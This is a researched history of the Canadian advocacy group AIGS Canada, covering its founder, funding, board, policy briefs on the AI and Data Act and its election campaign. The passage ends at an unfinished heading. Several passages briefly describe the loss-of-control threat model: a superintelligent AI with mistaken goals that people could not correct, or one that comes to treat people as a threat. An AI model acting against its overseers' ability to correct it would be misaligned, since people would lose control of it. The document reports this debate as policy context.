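# AI Governance and Safety Canada: founding, leadership and organizational history

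## Before 2022: the founder and his first advocacy group

AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada, or GSIA Canada in French) is a small nonpartisan not-for-profit that urges the Canadian government to act on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Its founder and executive director, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, works from Ottawa, and the rest of its team and board live across the country, from Victoria to Moncton. On its website, AIGS Canada traces its origin to a question about what people can do "in Canada, and from Canada" to make AI turn out well. It wants the country to lead abroad as well as pass good laws at home. It runs events, a newsletter and an online discussion community, and takes policy proposals to politicians and officials. It says individual Canadian donors fund its work.

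Tessari L'Allié had tried to build a similar group once before, in Toronto in 2017. He planned more than the group could carry out, and the people he asked for help raised an objection to AI campaigning. He has had to answer versions of that objection ever since.

### The fear, the movement and the legal form

AIGS Canada worries most about superintelligence (sometimes shortened to ASI), meaning AI that would surpass people at essentially all mental tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the nearer milestone of human-level ability across many subjects. The fear is that people could lose control of a superintelligent system. A machine pursues the goal it has, which may differ from the goal its makers intended, and people ordinarily correct this by noticing the difference and changing the machine. A system that could out-think them might not give them the chance. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell,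 2023), a feature for the Canadian business news site The Logic, gives the standard example of an AI that takes an order to make as many paperclips as possible too literally and wipes out humanity in the process.

In October 2025, more than 1,500 people signed an open letter calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reports that both scientists had also long worried about AGI. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported on the same letter and its warning that the technology could surpass human control. Other experts reject the premise. Richard Sutton, another Canadian pioneer of the field, read several of the best-known authors on the subject and told Brownell that he found their disaster scenarios implausible: "I look for it, and I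 do not see an argument."

In an interview with Nichol (2025), Tessari L'Allié reasoned that human intelligence stays the same while AI improves daily, so it is "only a matter of time" before AI outperforms people in every domain. Concluding that this would lead to a loss of control also requires the claim about mistaken goals, on which Sutton and the worried scientists disagree.

Some of the early money for work on AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use their careers and donations to do the most good. According to Brownell, the philosopher William MacAskill helped persuade effective altruists to give great weight to distant generations, and most of their attention moved from health in poor countries to AI. Critics replied that concern for the far future gives the wealthy an excuse to neglect people who are worse off today. Tessari L'Allié, who received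 two personal grants from an effective altruist fund in 2022, told Brownell that it was "entirely valid to question the motives of people" but that those he had met in the movement were mostly "well-meaning nerds".

A group like AIGS Canada can incorporate as a not-for-profit corporation, a legal body that distributes no profit, without becoming a charity. To become one, it must apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, the federal tax authority, and operate exclusively for charitable purposes. According to the agency's *Differences between a registered charity and a non-profit organization*, a registered charity can issue official donation receipts for tax purposes and a non-profit organisation cannot, which makes fundraising easier for charities.

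In return for that advantage, charities used to face tight limits on political activity. In 2017 they could devote no more than 10% of their resources to nonpartisan political activity, because the Canada Revenue Agency interpreted a rule that "substantially all" resources go to charitable work as requiring at least 90%. An Ontario court found the limit unconstitutional in 2018, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq, and the federal government then removed it. Under the agency's *Public policy dialogue and development activities by charities* (2019), a charity may devote all its resources to advocating changes in law or policy, provided that this furthers a charitable purpose such as relieving poverty or protecting human life. It may not include political influence in its stated purposes, or support or oppose a party or candidate. The agency dates the change in the law to 13 December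 2018, about a year after Tessari L'Allié launched his first group.

### From climate politics to AI

Tessari L'Allié earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering and spent his early public life on climate change. He ran for office three times under the name Wyatt Tessari and lost by wide margins. In 2011 he ran for the federal Greens in Mégantic–L'Érable, a Quebec riding (electoral district), and got 655 votes. In 2013 he ran for the provincial Greens in Burnaby-Edmonds, British Columbia, and got 1,573. In October 2015 he ran federally again, in Burnaby South, and got 1,306. The Canadian Elections Database's *Wyatt Tessari* lists these counts, and Elections Database's *Wyatt Tessari* puts his shares of the vote at 1.5%, 8.7% and 2.8%.

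In 2015, the year of his last campaign, Tessari L'Allié started reading books that convinced him that AI, not climate change, was the defining issue of his generation, Brownell reported. One of them was *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection co-edited by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. It contains an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, who argued that simply assuming a superintelligent AI will be friendly "implies an obvious path to global catastrophe". Yudkowsky thought people have to work out how to give such a system human values before they build it. Brownell didn't say in which month Tessari L'Allié began reading these books, so it is unclear whether he was already having second thoughts when he ran in Burnaby South.

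By his own account, he then spent about four years researching what he should campaign for. This led to a book, *A Path Forward This Century*, which treats climate instability, job losses to automation, human enhancement and AGI as parts of one transition and sets out a vision of a good future. Replying to a reader online as WyattTessari, he attributed the book's limits as political philosophy to having "no formal training in philosophy/ethics/politics, just a bachelor's in engineering". But he stood by its priorities, comparing the digital transition to the arrival of agriculture and industry. He put preserving life ahead of even relieving extreme suffering, a conclusion he said he had not reached lightly. *Wyatt Tessari L'Allié*, a speaker page for the FWD50 conference, also lists filmmaking among his earlier occupations.

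### The Centre for Human Success

In the autumn of 2017, without waiting for the book, he launched the Centre for Human Success in Toronto to campaign on AI safety and on what he and his colleagues called technological unemployment (the displacement of human workers by machines). The group had one full-time volunteer and six part-timers. By its own count, it held more than a dozen events in three months on a budget of C$700.

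The group borrowed its argument from climate politics. Its launch announcement quoted Seth Baum, who directed an American institute on global catastrophic risks. Baum had pointed out that the United States still had little climate policy despite a large research literature on the subject, and had blamed politics rather than the research. Tessari L'Allié and his volunteers concluded that AI policy also lacked public pressure. They planned to supply it through events, petitions, letter-writing and even door-to-door canvassing, until politicians saw that the subject could win votes. They hoped to become for AI what the campaign group 350.org was for climate. They also claimed to be the first and only advocacy group in Canada for their two causes, and AIGS Canada would later claim a first as well.

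The group planned to address unemployment first and superintelligence later. WyattTessari explained that this order suited the electoral calendar. Ontario would vote in 2018, and provinces have more say over labour policy. The federal election, a better fit for foreign policy and global governance, would follow in 2019. Starting with the easier subject would also let the group gain experience and contacts.

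The announcement set targets for the first annual general meeting, at the end of June 2018:

- a community of at least 5,000 people in Canada, with small events every week and at least one of 50 to 100 people each month;
- a petition asking the Canadian government to start global talks on managing AI risks, with more than 2,000 signatures within three months of its launch in early 2018;
- C$15,000 by 1 February, to help hire a first full-time employee, and C$75,000 by 30 June, to support two.

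These numbers were ambitious for seven volunteers. The group noted that the largest of three earlier Canadian AI petitions on Change.org had drawn fewer than 500 signatures. It also planned to expand to other big cities by the end of 2018, build an online tool for people whose jobs were at risk, and take part in the Ontario election by hosting all-candidates debates and giving the parties scorecards.

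The Centre's legal status at that point is unclear. In its announcement, the group called itself "a registered non-profit" but also listed incorporation among the tasks for November and December. The tax authority registers charities, not non-profit organisations, so "registered" probably refers to incorporation, which the group had not yet completed according to its own timetable. It continued to call itself a registered non-profit on its events page, but it gave no corporation number or date in either place, and the group is the only source for the claim.

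Charitable status would have suited the plan badly, because a group that existed to run petitions and letter campaigns would have immediately exceeded the 10% limit. The scorecards might have caused trouble even under the looser rules that came later, because the 2019 guidance forbids a charity to mark party positions it likes with green checkmarks and those it dislikes with red crosses. Tessari L'Allié described the Centre as strictly nonpartisan and said that he no longer belonged to any party, but a nonpartisan group's work can still be entirely political.

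### The objection to starting early

A friend of the group posted the announcement on an online forum for effective altruists, with a request for volunteers, money, mentors and criticism. One commenter soon worried that by "getting in early" the Centre might make AI a serious political question sooner, and that this could do harm. The commenter thought the group should first build skills and networks by working on an issue already in Canadian politics, such as a basic income, and turn to AI once others had raised the subject and there was a clear policy goal. Another had heard quite a few people say that public outreach might politicise AI and do more harm than good, and added that the announcement did not make clear what political action the group wanted.

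WyattTessari conceded part of this, writing that starting with unemployment was close to what the first commenter proposed. He responded to the concern about politicisation by saying that Elon Musk's warnings had already begun public outreach on AI, and that "holding back won't stop that". He argued that the public would grasp the stakes sooner or later, so it was best to be there early, frame the debate constructively and address people across the political spectrum. He said nobody could know when superintelligence would become a mainstream concern, and he was ready to accept some mess along the way. The group was still defining its concrete demands on technology governance, societal resilience and global coordination.

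The reply is a good argument against the idea that silence would keep AI out of politics, but a weaker one against the narrower worry about timing. A campaign without settled demands could still cause an inevitable debate to start too soon or start badly. His reassurance also fit poorly with the group's timetable. The petition on AI risks was due in early 2018, before the Ontario election, even though it concerned global talks, which he had placed in the later, federal stage of the plan.

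A third commenter asked how the Centre would find out if it were doing more harm than good. Tessari L'Allié called this a tough question and mentioned expert feedback, popular support and "a healthy dose of ongoing critical thought", but none of these is a test that the group could fail. Someone who later spoke with him and a colleague was then more confident that they would think about the risks and respond to feedback, but still not convinced that the plan was useful.

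### What became of the group

The Centre for Human Success seems to have turned into a place for talks. It has 607 members on the events site Meetup, about an eighth of the 5,000 it wanted, and joining takes only a click. Its description mentions "sparking a discussion" on AI, human enhancement, unemployment and climate, but not petitions or elections. No public record has turned up of a petition result, a fundraising total, a paid employee or when the group stopped work. It may have met some of its targets without any record surviving, but the membership figure makes it unlikely that it met the main one.

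The events on record ranged well beyond AI. Tessari L'Allié gave a series of half-hour lunchtime talks at the Centre for Social Innovation, a shared workspace in Toronto. *Lunch & Learn*, the notice for the second talk, offered a shortened version of his 6 November keynote on biotechnology and the future of the human species. The fourth talk covered the greatest risks of the century, and the last covered AGI. He also moderated a free public debate on whether humans should remain masters of AI, in which one speaker looked forward to "championing the rule of machines". The debate notice, Room for Debate's *Be it Resolved*, mentions a 2018 book in another speaker's biography, so the debate took place in 2018 or later. Tessari L'Allié's biography is the same in both notices, including the mention of an "upcoming book", which suggests that the events were not far apart.

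The group was almost certainly too small to have politicised AI in Canada, so its brief existence is weak evidence for either side of the forum argument. AI reached a wide public only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and prominent scientists began signing open letters about its dangers. "It's just logically gratifying to know that we weren't crazy," Tessari L'Allié told Brownell in 2023. He had moved from Toronto to Ottawa in 2021 to work on AI advocacy closer to the federal government. In 2022 he introduced himself online, giving his name as Wyatt, as Canada's new "field-builder" for AI safety and governance, with a grant that had come through in June.

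## 2022 to January 2024: from a personal grant to an incorporated organisation

The grant came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is linked to effective altruism and supports work on threats to humanity's long-term future. It went to Tessari L'Allié personally because he had no organisation yet. Within two years he had founded one, run out of money to pay its staff, and advised a House of Commons committee on improving the federal government's AI bill.

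### Two grants and a Slack community

*April 2023*, a report on the fund's payouts by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), lists two grants to him. The fund approved US$87,000 in May 2022 to "connect, expand and enable the AGI safety community in Canada", and US$17,000 in February 2023 as a three-month stipend for nearly the same purpose. Brownell's *Doom, Inc* gives the same amounts but misdates the second grant to 2022. By February 2023 the fund had less money and had raised its standards to a level that would have ruled out more than a quarter of its earlier 2022 grants. Its managers published no assessment of his work, but they presumably thought it had gone well enough to renew the funding.

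Posting as Wyatt in late August 2022, he announced a server on the chat service Slack, an events calendar, some proposed projects and a monthly newsletter. He wanted Canada to become "a net positive force on the world stage for transformational AI". By his recollection, the country then had a couple of local meetups and a few dozen people who had come across the worries about AGI and wanted to do something about them. Mario Gibney, who had founded the Toronto AI safety meetup, became his co-founder. Evan Murphy, an AI safety researcher in Vancouver, and Briana Brownell, the founder of an AI startup in Saskatoon, joined them to form an interim board. (Briana Brownell is not the Claire Brownell who wrote *Doom, Inc*.)

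That autumn they chose a name, built a website and went to as many AI conferences as they could. This time Tessari L'Allié put building a network before campaigning, which was closer to what his critics on the forum had advised in 2017.

### When AIGS Canada began

Tessari L'Allié says that AIGS Canada launched in 2022, which seems to refer to the community, and was incorporated on 4 April 2023. A press release and AIGS Canada's *News* both date the launch of the not-for-profit to 1 April 2023. However, the release's web address contains the digits 230404, and 1 April was a Saturday while 4 April was a Tuesday, so the founders may have written the release for 1 April and published it on 4 April. The incorporation date rests only on Tessari L'Allié's statement.

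The group made public statements before it legally existed. On 29 March it responded to an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called on AI companies to pause the training of more powerful systems. In June it endorsed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

In the launch release, *AIGS Canada Announces The Launch Of Its Not-For-Profit*, Tessari L'Allié and Gibney (2023) described a "cross-partisan" network with members in academia, industry, the public service and civil society. They planned to spend the first year enlarging the community, lobbying government and building a national leadership network. Gibney said they had noticed in the tech industry how few resources went to AI safety. Tessari L'Allié called AIGS Canada the first organisation in the country dedicated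 to the safe development of advanced AI. He had made a similar claim for the Centre for Human Success, so the later claim holds only if the Centre doesn't count because its causes also included unemployment.

### Turning down foreign money

The founders had decided that AIGS Canada most needed to influence the Canadian government directly. Tessari L'Allié has given two reasons why the usual funders of AI safety could not pay for this. They were mostly American, so their money could look like foreign interference and damage the group's credibility in Ottawa. They were also charities, and he understood that they could not fund its core political work. The recent collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist, had also hurt effective altruism's reputation.

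The argument from credibility is the stronger of the two. Opponents of a group that asks a government to regulate an industry could easily attack it for being funded by an American billionaire. The legal argument is less absolute, because the Long-Term Future Fund did sometimes pay for attempts to change government policy. Bergal and colleagues list a grant to an individual "to lobby the CFTC", the American commodities regulator. Paying a foreign organisation to lobby a foreign parliament would still have been a bigger step, and a charity could reasonably refuse to take it.

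Foreign money helped to start AIGS Canada, although the corporation then declined to take any. Tessari L'Allié told Brownell that the two grants were for individuals, and that AIGS Canada relied on small and medium-sized donors and did not accept foreign funding. That distinction is legally real, but the fund approved the second grant only about two months before the incorporation, when the group already had a name, a website and an interim board. The purpose of that grant was to build the community that AIGS Canada then represented.

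The founders first appealed to about 50 members of the community, with modest success. They hired contractors for operations and communications and published an opinion piece in the *Toronto Star*. In July and August 2023 they had promising conversations with two large donors, but neither gave any money. They ended the contracts, Gibney had to step back, and Tessari L'Allié carried on as the only staff member, unpaid and partly on borrowed money. He recalls that his own grant had run out in April. A year's funding received in June 2022, plus a three-month extension, should have lasted until about September 2023, unless the first grant covered work he had already begun.

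Most of this comes from his account alone, though the group's own notices are consistent with the part about Gibney, who was director of partnerships in April and only a co-founder and adviser by October. It is unclear how much the rule against foreign money contributed to the failure. The rule certainly reduced the number of people AIGS Canada could ask, but the obvious foreign funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, was also short of money. In July 2023 it had less than US$1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly 40% of the grants that met its standards. If AIGS Canada had been willing to apply again, the fund might well have refused or told it to wait.

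### A white paper and two new boards

In 2017, people complained that the Centre for Human Success did not say what it wanted politicians to do. With no money for a media campaign, Tessari L'Allié and his volunteers answered that complaint by writing a white paper of policy recommendations to the federal government. They published it on 18 October 2023. AIGS Canada's *AIGS Unveils "Governing AI"* describes the paper as the joint work of experts and members across the country.

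The paper's first recommendation was a central AI agency. It also recommended investment in research on AI governance and safety, leadership in global talks, a national conversation about AI, and legislation. According to a summary of AIGS Canada's *Governing AI*, the agency would be an expert team inside the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. It would follow developments in AI, inform the country's leaders, talk to the provinces and coordinate federal action. AIGS Canada did not think the industry department was suited to this role, because no single department had the mandate or the incentives to balance all the interests involved. AIGS Canada wanted significant progress by the end of June 2024, eight months away. It now states in *Our Work* that the government adopted the paper's top recommendation.

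Six days before the paper came out, AIGS Canada announced a board of advisers to give feedback on policy, advise on strategy and make the group more visible. Gibney joined it with three people from outside:

- Céline Castets-Renard, a University of Ottawa professor who specialises in AI law in Canada and Europe;
- Nisarg Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who led research on AI ethics at the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute;
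- Darren McKee, a senior policy adviser and the host of a podcast, *The Reality Check*.

The two professors gave a group with one full-time worker some academic standing in the subjects it wanted to discuss. McKee brought experience in policy and public communication. He had received US$50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2022 for a general-audience book on the threat of AGI, so two of the people associated with AIGS Canada that autumn had accepted money from the fund.

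In December the board of directors grew from three members to seven. AIGS Canada announced on 20 December that Briana Brownell had left for personal reasons, Murphy and Tessari L'Allié had stayed, and five people had joined. Deepy Sur ran the Ontario Association of Social Workers and was interested in AI's effects on mental health. Gordon Vala-Webb, who became chair, had been a policy adviser in the Ontario Cabinet Office. Timothy Yeung was a product manager in Vancouver with an accounting degree and long experience as president of a non-profit board. Sarah Hamel managed data strategy at TD, one of Canada's largest banks, and Geoff White was a public-interest lawyer who had worked on telecommunications.

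The five knew how to run non-profits, deal with governments and manage money, which the founders had been learning as they went. None came from AI safety research or, judging by their biographies, from effective altruism. Their skills meant the new board could supervise the organisation better, but it could not replace the full-time colleagues Tessari L'Allié had lost in the summer.

### The dispute with The Logic

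*Doom, Inc* appeared on 27 November 2023, between the two changes of board. Brownell argued that the open letters about AI were part of a coordinated, well-funded effort to persuade the public and lawmakers that AI threatened humanity's existence. The organisations behind the two best-known letters had both received money from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The president of the Future of Life Institute had also invited Ramón Brena, a retired researcher in Mexico, to sign the Center for AI Safety's statement. Brena had signed the earlier letter out of concern about job losses and the misuse of data, but he felt that "something was off" about the second and declined.

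Tessari L'Allié was the article's main Canadian example of an advocate who had benefited from this money. He had spoken on 21 October at a rally of about 20 people on Parliament Hill, one of several held that day to call for a ban on superintelligent AI. He told Brownell that AIGS Canada was not calling for a pause in AI development, though he shared the concerns of those who were.

The next day his group replied in AIGS Canada's *AIGS’s rebuttal to The Logic’s article “Doom Inc”*. It thought that it had come out of the article "relatively unscathed", but objected to what it read as an insinuation that people worried about AI had bad motives. It made five points:

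1. Brownell attacked the funders of AI safety without addressing the dangers that worried them, although Tessari L'Allié had repeatedly explained these to her.
2. Spending on making AI more capable was 100 times greater than spending on making it safe.
3. People did not worry about AI because of effective altruism, which neither controlled nor represented AIGS Canada.
4. Concern was much wider than the article implied. Hundreds of experts had signed the extinction statement, 28 countries including Canada had recognised potential catastrophic risks, and 83% of Americans in a poll believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.
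5. People who thought humanity was doomed would give up, not lobby for better policy.

The fund's records support Brownell's account of both grants, apart from the date of the second, and Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. AIGS Canada did not dispute any of this, but it did not mention in its reply that its founder had received the grants. The episode with Brena also shows that the organisations helped one another collect signatures. Anthony Aguirre, who directed the Future of Life Institute, readily acknowledged this to Brownell and said the organisations shared a goal. He added that the institute had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020.

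It is much harder to show that the money produced the beliefs. Tessari L'Allié was campaigning on AI in 2017, years before either grant, and he continued without pay when the grants ended. The money let him work full-time on a cause he already believed in, which is a good reason to disclose it but gives little reason to doubt his sincerity. Yoshua Bengio, the best-known Canadian signatory of the letters, told Brownell that he was not an effective altruist and had no affiliation with either organisation.

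AIGS Canada overstated some of its objections. Brownell described the danger of superintelligent AI and summarised Yudkowsky's essay on it, but she spent far more space on the personalities and philosophies of the people involved than on whether they were right. The first objection is therefore fair as a complaint about balance. The fourth is also partly fair because she left out the declaration by 28 countries, although she quoted the extinction statement in full and reported the innovation minister's remark that "everyone acknowledged" the risk at a summit in Britain.

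The spending comparison was unsourced, and it does not answer Brownell's question, because a small amount of money can have a large influence on a small field. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told her that abundant effective altruist funding had probably influenced which subjects junior academics chose. That could be true even if technology companies spent 100 times as much on something else.

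The article also supports AIGS Canada's decision to refuse foreign money. Brownell could report two grants to one man, with a clear explanation of whom they were for. If the organisation had still relied on American grants in November 2023, when it was asking Parliament to impose strict rules on AI companies, it would have found it much harder to avoid damage to its reputation.

### The AI and Data Act

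The government had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, as part of Bill C-27, a larger bill on privacy and digital matters. The Act would regulate "high-impact" AI systems. By the autumn of 2023, a House of Commons committee was studying it, and several witnesses wanted to separate the Act from the rest of the bill or start again.

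On 3 November Tessari L'Allié (2023) sent the committee a 22-page brief that called for a thorough rewrite. He explained that AIGS Canada would set out what it thought Canadians needed, then help the committee decide on compromises. If time had not mattered, he too would have preferred to separate the Act and reintroduce it after long consultation, but he thought AI was moving too quickly and urged members to repair the Act instead of dropping it. AIGS Canada's *AIGS submits comprehensive Bill C-27 recommendations* called the brief the most comprehensive and forward-looking that the committee had received on the Act so far.

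He proposed to sort AI systems into four groups and treat each differently:

| Level of risk | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A system able to design weapons of mass destruction | A moratorium, with exceptions only for systems proved safe beyond reasonable doubt |
| High, general-purpose | A chatbot that can write malware or push users towards suicide | Licences, audits, incident reports, security standards and public consultation before release |
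| High, single-purpose | An algorithm that makes hiring or court decisions | The Act's existing rules for high-impact systems |
| Moderate or low | Netflix recommendations | No regulation under the Act |

This would require developers of the most dangerous systems to show that a system is safe before building it, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Most of the AI that Canadians used or built would fall into the last group, so the proposal was less sweeping than the top of the table suggests. He also wanted the Act to cover open-source AI, political parties, and the government and its contractors, and proposed a Canadian AI safety and ethics commission to enforce the strictest rules. He warned against copying the European Union's AI Act, which he thought too rigid and poorly suited to general-purpose systems.

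On 28 November the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee detailed amendments, which added rules for general-purpose systems. AIGS Canada welcomed them, but its brief deserves little credit for them. According to the minister's letter, published by the innovation department (ISED, 2023), he had already outlined areas for possible amendment on 26 September, and the committee had asked for the drafts two days later. The group may have had some influence before the brief, since it had taken part in the department's roundtables on a voluntary code for generative AI.

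Tessari L'Allié testified in person on 29 January 2024. In the transcript, openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he described two dangers from AI that is smarter than people. Someone could use it to make weapons of mass destruction, or it could come to treat people as a threat, and people would be unable to stop it. He added that workers would become steadily less useful as AI and robots overtook them. He said many leading experts expected human-level AI within two to five years, and that engineers at the leading companies had told his group there was a 5 to 10% chance of it in 2024.

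Todd Bailey, a lawyer for the AI industry group Scale AI, had just told the committee that "Fear is not a worthy legislator". When the Conservative MP Rick Perkins asked how to reconcile the two views, Bailey replied that experts put any world-ending risk perhaps 20 or 30 years away, as openparliament.ca records. Tessari L'Allié answered that computing power, data and investment were all growing exponentially, and compared the situation to COVID, which had seemed like nothing until suddenly it was something. Neither man named the experts he was relying on. The COVID comparison shows how a trend can take people by surprise, but gives no reason to expect this one to continue. The case for preparing early holds even if Tessari L'Allié's shorter forecast is wrong, because a law takes years to write and bring into force.

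He had some support in the room. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics at the University of Toronto, wanted Parliament to pass the Act as soon as possible and to address potentially catastrophic risks from large models. "I don't think this is just fear talking," she said. Nicole Janssen, who ran an AI company in Edmonton, called the bill necessary and a solid step. Two months earlier she had told Brownell she was relieved that policymakers were not fixating on doomsday.

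On 1 March, Tessari L'Allié (2024) offered the promised compromises in a second brief, *Feedback on the Minister’s amendments and updated recommendations*, which reduced his requests to five and supplied wording for them. He now preferred the minister's list of high-impact uses to his own four fixed groups because regulators could update it. But he wanted the list to include dangerous abilities as well, since an AI that can deceive people or modify itself might cause harm in a laboratory before anyone had decided what to use it for. He repeated his objection to the exemptions for government and open-source AI. If an independent commission was too big a change, he would accept giving its powers to the AI and data commissioner, under parliamentary oversight. His remaining requests were for a flexible list of the businesses the Act covered and a named person in each company who would be legally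 responsible.

Parliament never enacted any of it. The Act failed along with the rest of Bill C-27 in January 2025, as the law professor Teresa Scassa later told the same committee (openparliament.ca).

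## February 2024 to mid-2025: volunteers arrive and two public projects fall short

A week after he finished testifying on the AI and Data Act, Tessari L'Allié broke his femur in an accident. He was still the only person working full-time for AIGS Canada, and he was unpaid. He also has a chronic condition that can cause severe fatigue and make it painful to look at a screen, so the organisation's work slowed whenever his did. Over the next year and a half, AIGS Canada gained hundreds of volunteers and attempted two large public projects, neither of which achieved what he wanted. Most of the internal details come from the account he published in 2026, though some details of the second project can be checked against public records.

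On 22 February 2024, the public broadcaster CBC interviewed him on its main news programme, *The National*, about the growing risks of deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, video or audio of real people. AIGS Canada says the interview came after it signed the open letter *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*. That summer Gibney appeared on a podcast episode, *How are Canadians confronting the dangers posed by AI?*, but the show was aimed at effective altruists, many of whom already knew the arguments.

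### Running an organisation on spare hours

So many people offered to help in 2024 that AIGS Canada had to set up a process for taking them on. In AIGS Canada's *Volunteering*, the group divides them into three levels:

- Explorers join the Slack community, attend events and learn about AI in Canada. They have no regular tasks, though they may help occasionally.
- Supporters work a few hours a week on small projects. After two months of regular work they can list the role on LinkedIn.
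- Team leaders and core staff, whom AIGS Canada recruits from the supporters, carry out its main functions.

Seven teams cover advocacy, events, analysis, communications, policy, tech support and operations. Explorers can't choose tech support or operations, which need only a few people with special skills.

Volunteers gathered news about AI, helped with local events, built the group's technical systems and worked on its communications strategy. They also developed a course on Canadian AI policy. One volunteer, who had worked in school and adult education, used free tools to build the course website, its forms and an automated system for the facilitators. Free tools mattered because the organisation took in only about C$40,000 in 2024.

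Kathrin Gardhouse rose furthest among the volunteers. A lawyer trained in Germany and Ontario, she had run a privacy and records programme at a Toronto bank and was working part-time for several consulting firms. AIGS Canada's biography of her, *Kathrin Gardhouse*, dates her volunteering as policy lead to January 2024. Tessari L'Allié remembers that she joined, took on projects immediately and was soon promoted, so the biography may treat her joining and her promotion as one step. She was not on the board that AIGS Canada announced in December 2023, but later joined it and became its secretary.

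With her help, AIGS Canada kept giving policy advice while its director looked for funding. In June 2024 it updated its white paper, adding a call for a ministry of AI. In September it advised the innovation department on allocating computing power for AI, and in January 2025 it commented on the federal rules for automated government decisions.

Gardhouse's career also illustrates a weakness of relying on volunteers. AIGS Canada kept her expertise, but her work for other organisations took priority. She came from privacy law and began working professionally in AI governance while volunteering. According to the University of Toronto's *Kathrin Gardhouse*, she held a 2025 research fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI, where she wrote about enforcement of the European Union's AI Act. She then became a senior associate at The Future Society, which does similar policy work in Europe. The Institute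 for Law & AI's *Kathrin Gardhouse* confirms that she kept her positions at AIGS Canada and taught a course on Canadian AI policy.

By 2026 Tessari L'Allié counted more than 700 volunteer sign-ups and 1,500 people whom AIGS Canada had connected online and through events. Neither number measures how many people were working. Someone can fill in the form and become an explorer without agreeing to do anything regularly, and the sign-up total presumably still includes people who have left. The 1,500 could include anyone who came to a single event, and many people probably appear in both counts. AIGS Canada's *Who we are* listed a team of seven in late 2025, including the director. The number of regular volunteers was somewhere between the other six and 700, probably much closer to six.

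Even the best volunteers, Tessari L'Allié writes, could usually give only a few hours a week. Others had time because they were between jobs, and they stepped back when they found work. He therefore had to divide tasks among several people and replace volunteers often. The volunteers also worked in two languages and across five time zones. The research analyst lived in Moncton, four hours ahead of the events lead in Victoria, so it was hard to find an hour when both were free. By late 2025, AIGS Canada had a volunteer to manage the other volunteers.

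He considers the lack of full-time colleagues a bigger problem than money or his health. The volunteer model suited work that people could split into small pieces and finish at their own pace, such as a course or a comment on a government directive. It worked much less well for a public campaign, which had to meet journalists' deadlines and election dates even when volunteers were busy.

### The National Conversation on AI

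In 2023 AIGS Canada had recommended that the government hold a national conversation about AI. Early in 2024 it decided to start one itself, with a pilot series of public events where participants would hear where AI was heading and say what kind of future they wanted. The project was also meant to raise money. Appeals to individual donors had not raised enough, and Tessari L'Allié hoped that companies or unions would sponsor something useful to the country and less political than lobbying.

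Several universities and civil society organisations were interested, and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the idea. But after five months of work AIGS Canada had found no major sponsor, and it shelved the project.

Tessari L'Allié does not say whom he approached or how much he asked for, so it is hard to tell whether sponsors disliked the idea or doubted that such a small group could carry it out. Endorsing a project requires little of the endorser, so Bengio's support was weak evidence that anyone would fund it. Corporate sponsorship might have created a problem, because a group that wanted strict rules for AI companies would have had to explain taking money from a business that used or sold AI. Sponsorship from a union worried about its members' jobs would have been easier to defend.

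The director, AIGS Canada's only full-time worker, used up the rest of his savings over the five months. By the summer of 2024 he was about to stop working full-time for the organisation when two new donors, whom he has not named, gave just enough to keep him on. Its survival still depended on a handful of people.

### From policy papers to an election campaign

In September 2024 the group considered what Canada needed most, and the directors concluded that policy recommendations were still essential but too easy for a government to ignore on their own. Fraser Green, whom Tessari L'Allié calls a veteran political expert, had joined the board sometime after December 2023. Tessari L'Allié links the conclusion to Green's arrival but does not say what Green proposed.

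Their plan depended on a forecast of Canadian politics. Polls pointed to a Conservative victory in an autumn 2025 election. The directors thought that neither Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, nor Justin Trudeau, the Liberal prime minister, would act on the arguments without pressure from voters. They also thought it very plausible that this would be the last federal election before someone built superintelligence. Canadian elections are normally about four years apart, so that meant superintelligence before about 2029.

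The result was the Coalition for Responsible AI, which Tessari L'Allié describes as mainly a communications campaign to engage the public, get AIGS Canada into the news, attract donors and make AI an election issue. To support its case, AIGS Canada reported in *AIGS launches new Coalition for Responsible AI* (2025) that MPs had asked 14 questions about AI during Question Period in the previous session, compared with 141 about supply management, the system that controls the production and price of dairy, poultry and eggs. It also complained that more than 95% of the C$2.4 billion for AI in the 2024 federal budget went to speeding up development, leaving less than 5% for affected workers and safety research.

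The comparison with supply management is a fair illustration of what organised voters can do. It also took Tessari L'Allié back to his diagnosis of 2017, when he had blamed the lack of AI policy on a lack of public pressure. This time he had specific demands, which he set out in Nichol's *AI @ A Crossroads* (2025):

1. Give government the resources to follow and respond to AI, including a ministry of AI with a seat in cabinet.
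2. Pass a law that bans dangerous forms of AI and encourages safe use of the rest, and support people whose jobs or communities it disrupts.
3. Champion global talks, with Canada bringing countries together.
4. Invest in research on AI governance and safety.
5. Hold a national conversation on AI.

Most of these came from the white papers, and the fifth revived the project AIGS Canada had just shelved. He was still not asking for a pause in AI development. He told Nichol that a few more years to prepare would be ideal, but that a pause would have to be enforced globally and nobody had yet proposed a workable way to do that. He also said that AI might outperform people at almost everything within one to three years.

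The coalition launched on 28 January 2025 with simultaneous events in four cities. The invitation to the Ottawa event, Ottawa Future Thinkers' *Coalition for Responsible AI*, accused Canada's leaders of "being asleep at the wheel" and promised to answer the concerns of millions of Canadians. Tessari L'Allié hosted the listing.

### Why few people heard of it

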